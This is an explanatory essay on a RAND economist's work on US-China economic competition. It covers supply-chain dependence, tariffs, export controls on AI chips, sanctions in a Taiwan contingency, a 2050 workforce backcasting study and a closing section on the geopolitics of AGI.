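Much of the competition between the United States and China takes place through trade, investment and technology, and Egel's recent work has moved towards these subjects. He co-edited a large volume on them, directs a RAND unit that advises the government on them, and in 2026 co-wrote a study of the workforce the United States would need to stay ahead. Egel has no known publications or public statements on advanced AI, though he co-wrote the 2019 article on AI in irregular warfare.

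### The 2025 volume and its companion studies

Egel and Shatz edited *U.S.-China Economic Competition*, but its findings are mainly the work of Almasalkhi and ten colleagues, whom RAND's citation lists as authors. The volume covers supply chains, energy, trade rules, US measures against China, Chinese private companies, and Chinese students who return home after studying in the United States.

The wider project also included a foresight exercise and two games. *Build Thee More Stately Mansions*, by Popper, Silberglitt and colleagues, appears to report on the foresight exercise. Experts from outside RAND imagined a US economy in 2040 that met the country's domestic and security needs, benefited its partners and could compete with its adversaries. They then worked out what such an economy would require and which strategies might lead to it. Egel is not a listed author of the paper.

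In the games, several countries tried to keep their economies healthy while dealing with one another and with the private sector. Such a game can reveal reactions that a planner working alone would miss. For instance, if one country subsidises chip factories, a second may match the subsidy, and companies may then use each country's offer to seek more from the other. But a game has few players and is repeated only a few times, so it can't show how likely any of these reactions is.

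### How dependence on China spreads through supply chains

One chapter of the 2025 volume measures how closely supply chains tie countries together and examines ways to separate them. The global economy has become more interconnected since the mid-1990s, and Almasalkhi and colleagues attribute this largely to many countries' growing reliance on China for the parts and materials that go into other products.

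Trade statistics alone understate this reliance, because a part from Mexico may contain Chinese components. Economists usually deal with the problem by using input-output tables, which record what each industry in each country buys from every other. In the simplest case:

total exposure to China = direct purchases from China + purchases from others × Chinese share of those purchases

Suppose a US carmaker gets 5% of its inputs from China and 20% from Mexico, and that 30% of the value of the Mexican parts comes from China. Its total exposure to China is 5% + (20% × 0.3), or 11%. If it replaces its Chinese suppliers with Mexican ones, its direct exposure falls to zero, but its total exposure only falls to 25% × 0.3, or 7.5%, a reduction of less than a third. Real tables repeat this step for the suppliers' suppliers, and so on down the chain.

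Almasalkhi and colleagues conclude that separating from China would be very costly. They suggest that investing in technology with allies, lowering the cost of trade with allies and developing alternative goods can be efficient ways to reduce the dependence over time. A standard model of trade helps to explain why. If buyers choose between a Chinese and an allied supplier, China's share of their purchases is roughly

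China's share = p_C^−4 / (p_C^−4 + p_A^−4)

where p_C and p_A are the two suppliers' prices, including the cost of trade, and 4 is a typical value for how strongly buyers respond to price. If both prices start at $100, each supplier has half the market. A 10% tariff on the Chinese product cuts China's share to about 41% and raises buyers' average costs by 4.4%. Cutting the allied price to $91 reduces China's share by the same amount, but lowers buyers' costs by about 5%.

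The comparison is too favorable to the second policy, because making allied production cheaper may take years of subsidies, while a tariff brings in revenue. It also depends on the two products being close substitutes. For a mineral that only China refines in large quantities, buyers would respond far less to price, so a tariff would mostly make them pay more. This is presumably why the recommendations include building mineral processing plants in the United States and friendly countries.

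Governments can pay for these measures through subsidies and tax changes, or pass the cost to companies through laws and regulations. Almasalkhi and colleagues call deciding who pays a central policy challenge. They want governments to set broad, enforceable principles and let companies decide how to meet them. That makes sense where companies know their suppliers better than officials do, but a company has little reason to pay for a spare source of supply if most of the benefit would go to the rest of the country in a crisis.

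They also propose new trade rules based on "competitive neutrality", the principle that a company should not gain an unfair advantage from its ties to a government. Tariffs would account for both open and hidden subsidies. Hidden subsidies are hard to measure. If a state bank lends a company $1 billion at 3% when a commercial bank would charge 7%, the subsidy is $40 million a year, but someone has to establish what the commercial rate would have been. The United States would have to accept the same scrutiny. In August 2025 its government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel.

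### Did economic pressure on China work?

The volume's most contentious finding is that most coercive economic measures against China had limited success in meeting their strategic objectives and also affected the economies of the United States and its allies. Almasalkhi and colleagues found that cooperative measures had not transformed the relationship either, but had achieved narrower goals, possibly with wider benefits and at little cost.

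Recent history supports both parts of this finding. After two years of US tariffs, China promised in January 2020 to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. It bought none of the extra amount, although the pandemic disrupted trade. China had cooperated in 2019, when it placed all fentanyl-type drugs under control after American requests. Direct shipments to the United States fell sharply, but Mexican criminal groups began making the drug with Chinese chemicals.

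The comparison between coercion and cooperation is somewhat unfair because governments tend to use coercion for hard problems, such as changing how China runs its economy, and cooperation where the two sides already share an interest. Coercion would then fail more often even if it were the better tool for a given problem. A review of imposed measures can also miss threats that worked, since a successful threat never has to be carried out.

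In October 2022 the United States imposed export controls restricting sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The aim was to deny China a capability, which doesn't require its government to change its mind. ITIF, a Washington think tank focused on technology policy, argues for slowing China's advance in this way in *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* (2026). It argues that national power now depends on relative strength in industries such as semiconductors, machine tools, AI and aerospace. It considers competition in these industries mostly win-lose, so that China's gains come at the expense of the United States and its allies.

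If ITIF is right, a control can be worthwhile even when it hurts the US economy, provided that it hurts China more. But this argument needs evidence that controls slow China, and for how long. In 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a fairly advanced chip that SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, had made with older equipment. This proved that China could get around some of the controls. They may still have slowed it, because SMIC might have made better chips, more cheaply and in greater numbers, with the machines it could not buy.

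Controls can also weaken the companies they are meant to protect. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter of 2025 after the US government restricted sales of a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Lost sales leave less money for research and give Chinese chipmakers customers they might not otherwise have won. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved customers in China. Such frequent changes make it harder to tell what any one rule achieved.

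The finding of limited success and the case for controls can both be right. Tariffs meant to change China's economic system have achieved little, but controls on a few machines that China can't yet make may give the United States more time. Whether the controls are worthwhile depends on how it uses that time.

### China's defences and the Taiwan problem

Coercion has a poor record partly because China has prepared for it. In *China's Economic Deterrence Playbook*, Ghiretti, Taylor and Ellis (2025) argue that China has an effective system for discouraging economic pressure but no formal doctrine. China makes its critical sectors more resilient, encourages other countries to depend on it, keeps tools of retaliation ready, uses them often enough to be credible and prepares its population for economic shocks.

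China has retaliated, for example, by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. In April 2025, after the US raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. A magnet shortage forced Ford to stop production at a Chicago factory for a week in May. US officials considering new restrictions now have to take into account that the next shortage could be worse.

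*Economic Deterrence in a China Contingency* (Shatz, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) applies the question to Taiwan. It examines what economic measures the United States, Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom might take beforehand if China seemed very likely to blockade or invade Taiwan within three to six months. Egel is not one of the six authors, though his co-editor Shatz is the lead author and Timothy Heath also contributed to the 2025 volume.

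They conclude that sanctions alone are unlikely to deter an attack. The United States might impose them early, but its allies would be very unlikely to join without strong American pressure. Japan, for example, would have to consider the safety of its citizens and assets in China. The largest unknown is how well China has prepared for sanctions. China has made its economy less vulnerable to outside pressure, but its growth and employment still depend heavily on exports.

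Imposing sanctions before an attack can also weaken deterrence. The threat of sanctions deters China because it can avoid them by holding back. Once they are in place, China is already suffering some of the consequences of an attack, so it has less to lose by going ahead unless it believes that restraint would get them lifted. Shatz and colleagues recommend preparing plans in advance and saying publicly that they exist, which would preserve the threat without imposing the sanctions early. They also want sanctions to be part of a wider effort that includes diplomacy and visible military preparations.

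### What ESOU offers, and a study set in 2050

ESOU sells this kind of expertise to the US government. According to RAND, it carries out long studies, such as analyses of mineral supply chains, and quick analyses for officials who have to make a decision soon. The quick analyses include estimates of what a policy change would do and studies of economic endurance, which presumably examine how long a country could withstand a disruption. ESOU also brings together people from government, industry and universities, and gives officials access to analysts who know about private equity, investment banking and venture capital.

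This last service is useful because few officials have arranged a large private investment. But companies that help the government decide which industries are strategic may benefit from the decision, so it matters who attends the meetings and whether ESOU checks their advice against independent data. An analysis that takes a week also leaves less time for criticism than one that takes a year. Wenger, the associate director, manages the unit's quality assurance.

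The clearest example of Egel's current approach is a work of fiction, *The Men and Women of Project Firestar* (Egel, Scott and Vermeer, 2026). In it, a RAND analyst in 2050 looks back on how the United States built the workforce to establish an independent colony on Titan, Saturn's largest moon. In the story, this achievement outshines a crewed Chinese mission in 2030, the year by which China actually plans to land astronauts on the Moon. RAND, which published the study in July 2026, doesn't describe it as an ESOU product, but the study's method and stated goal of "technoeconomic leadership" match the unit's description of its own work.

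The method, called backcasting, starts with a desired future and works out what would have to happen first. It differs from forecasting, which projects present trends forward, as the study of Israelis and Palestinians did. Egel and the two co-authors aim only for order-of-magnitude estimates of the workforce needed.

A made-up example shows how such a calculation can work. Suppose a country has 600,000 engineers in a field, wants a million by 2050 and loses 3% of them to retirement and other jobs each year. Over 24 years, the number of new engineers it needs each year is

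N = (target − current workforce × 0.97^24) / 17.3

where 17.3 converts a steady yearly intake into the number still working at the end. The answer is about 41,000 a year, more than twice the 18,000 needed to keep the workforce at its present size. A government could compare that figure with the number of graduates and see early on whether it had a problem. Waiting until 2040 would leave too little time to train people.

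The workers needed depend heavily on the goal. A colony on Titan would require specialists in life support and long space flights, while competing with China in semiconductors would require more chemists and machine technicians. The fictional setting may help readers think beyond next year's budget, but estimates based on it will not necessarily apply to industries on Earth.

AI makes the answer even less certain. If AI let each engineer in the example do twice as much, the country would need only 500,000 engineers in 2050, and the required intake would fall from 41,000 a year to about 12,000. AI that could do most of the work on its own would change the question entirely. Any estimate of the workforce needed in 2050 therefore depends on a stated or unstated assumption about AI.

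Immigration is another way to close a shortage. The 2025 volume recommends keeping highly skilled Chinese immigrants in the United States and focusing security investigations on cases clearly linked to espionage or national security. Almasalkhi and colleagues acknowledge that people who return to China may take valuable knowledge with them, but think the United States may also benefit from the returnees' continuing business and research ties.

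### Egel and advanced AI

Egel's one known article on AI, the 2019 piece on irregular warfare, calls AI "an evolution, not a revolution" for this kind of conflict in its subtitle. This fits Egel's wider view that better data analysis helps in irregular warfare but can't replace trusted local partners. But the article appeared three years before ChatGPT and was not about AGI. AI that can hold persuasive conversations in many languages could affect people's loyalty directly, so the 2019 judgement is a poor guide to what Egel would say about advanced AI now.

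RAND has a large programme on the subject, but it is separate from Egel's unit. Mitre and Predd write in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that the programme began in December 2023 and that its main question is how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now runs this work within a different research division, Global and Emerging Risks, and funds it from RAND's own income and philanthropic gifts. The centre has run hundreds of simulations of crises caused by advanced AI. The centre's description does not mention Egel, and RAND's description of ESOU does not mention AI.

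The nearest documented link is through a colleague, Tobias Sytsma, who contributed to the 2025 volume on China and later wrote RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) alone. Sytsma asks when an early lead in AGI would bring lasting economic dominance rather than a temporary gain. The study bears on the dispute over export controls, but it isn't evidence of Egel's thinking.

With most technologies, rivals eventually copy the leader. AGI might be different if the leader could use it to speed up its own research and investment. Suppose a country is 10 points ahead on some measure of economic strength. If copying outpaces this self-reinforcement and the gap shrinks by 10% a year, the lead will be about 3.5 points after ten years. If self-reinforcement outpaces copying and the gap grows by 10% a year, the lead will be about 26 points. In the first case, export controls that hold China back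 for two years bring a modest, temporary benefit. In the second, that delay could matter for decades, and the United States might reasonably sacrifice much more to gain it.
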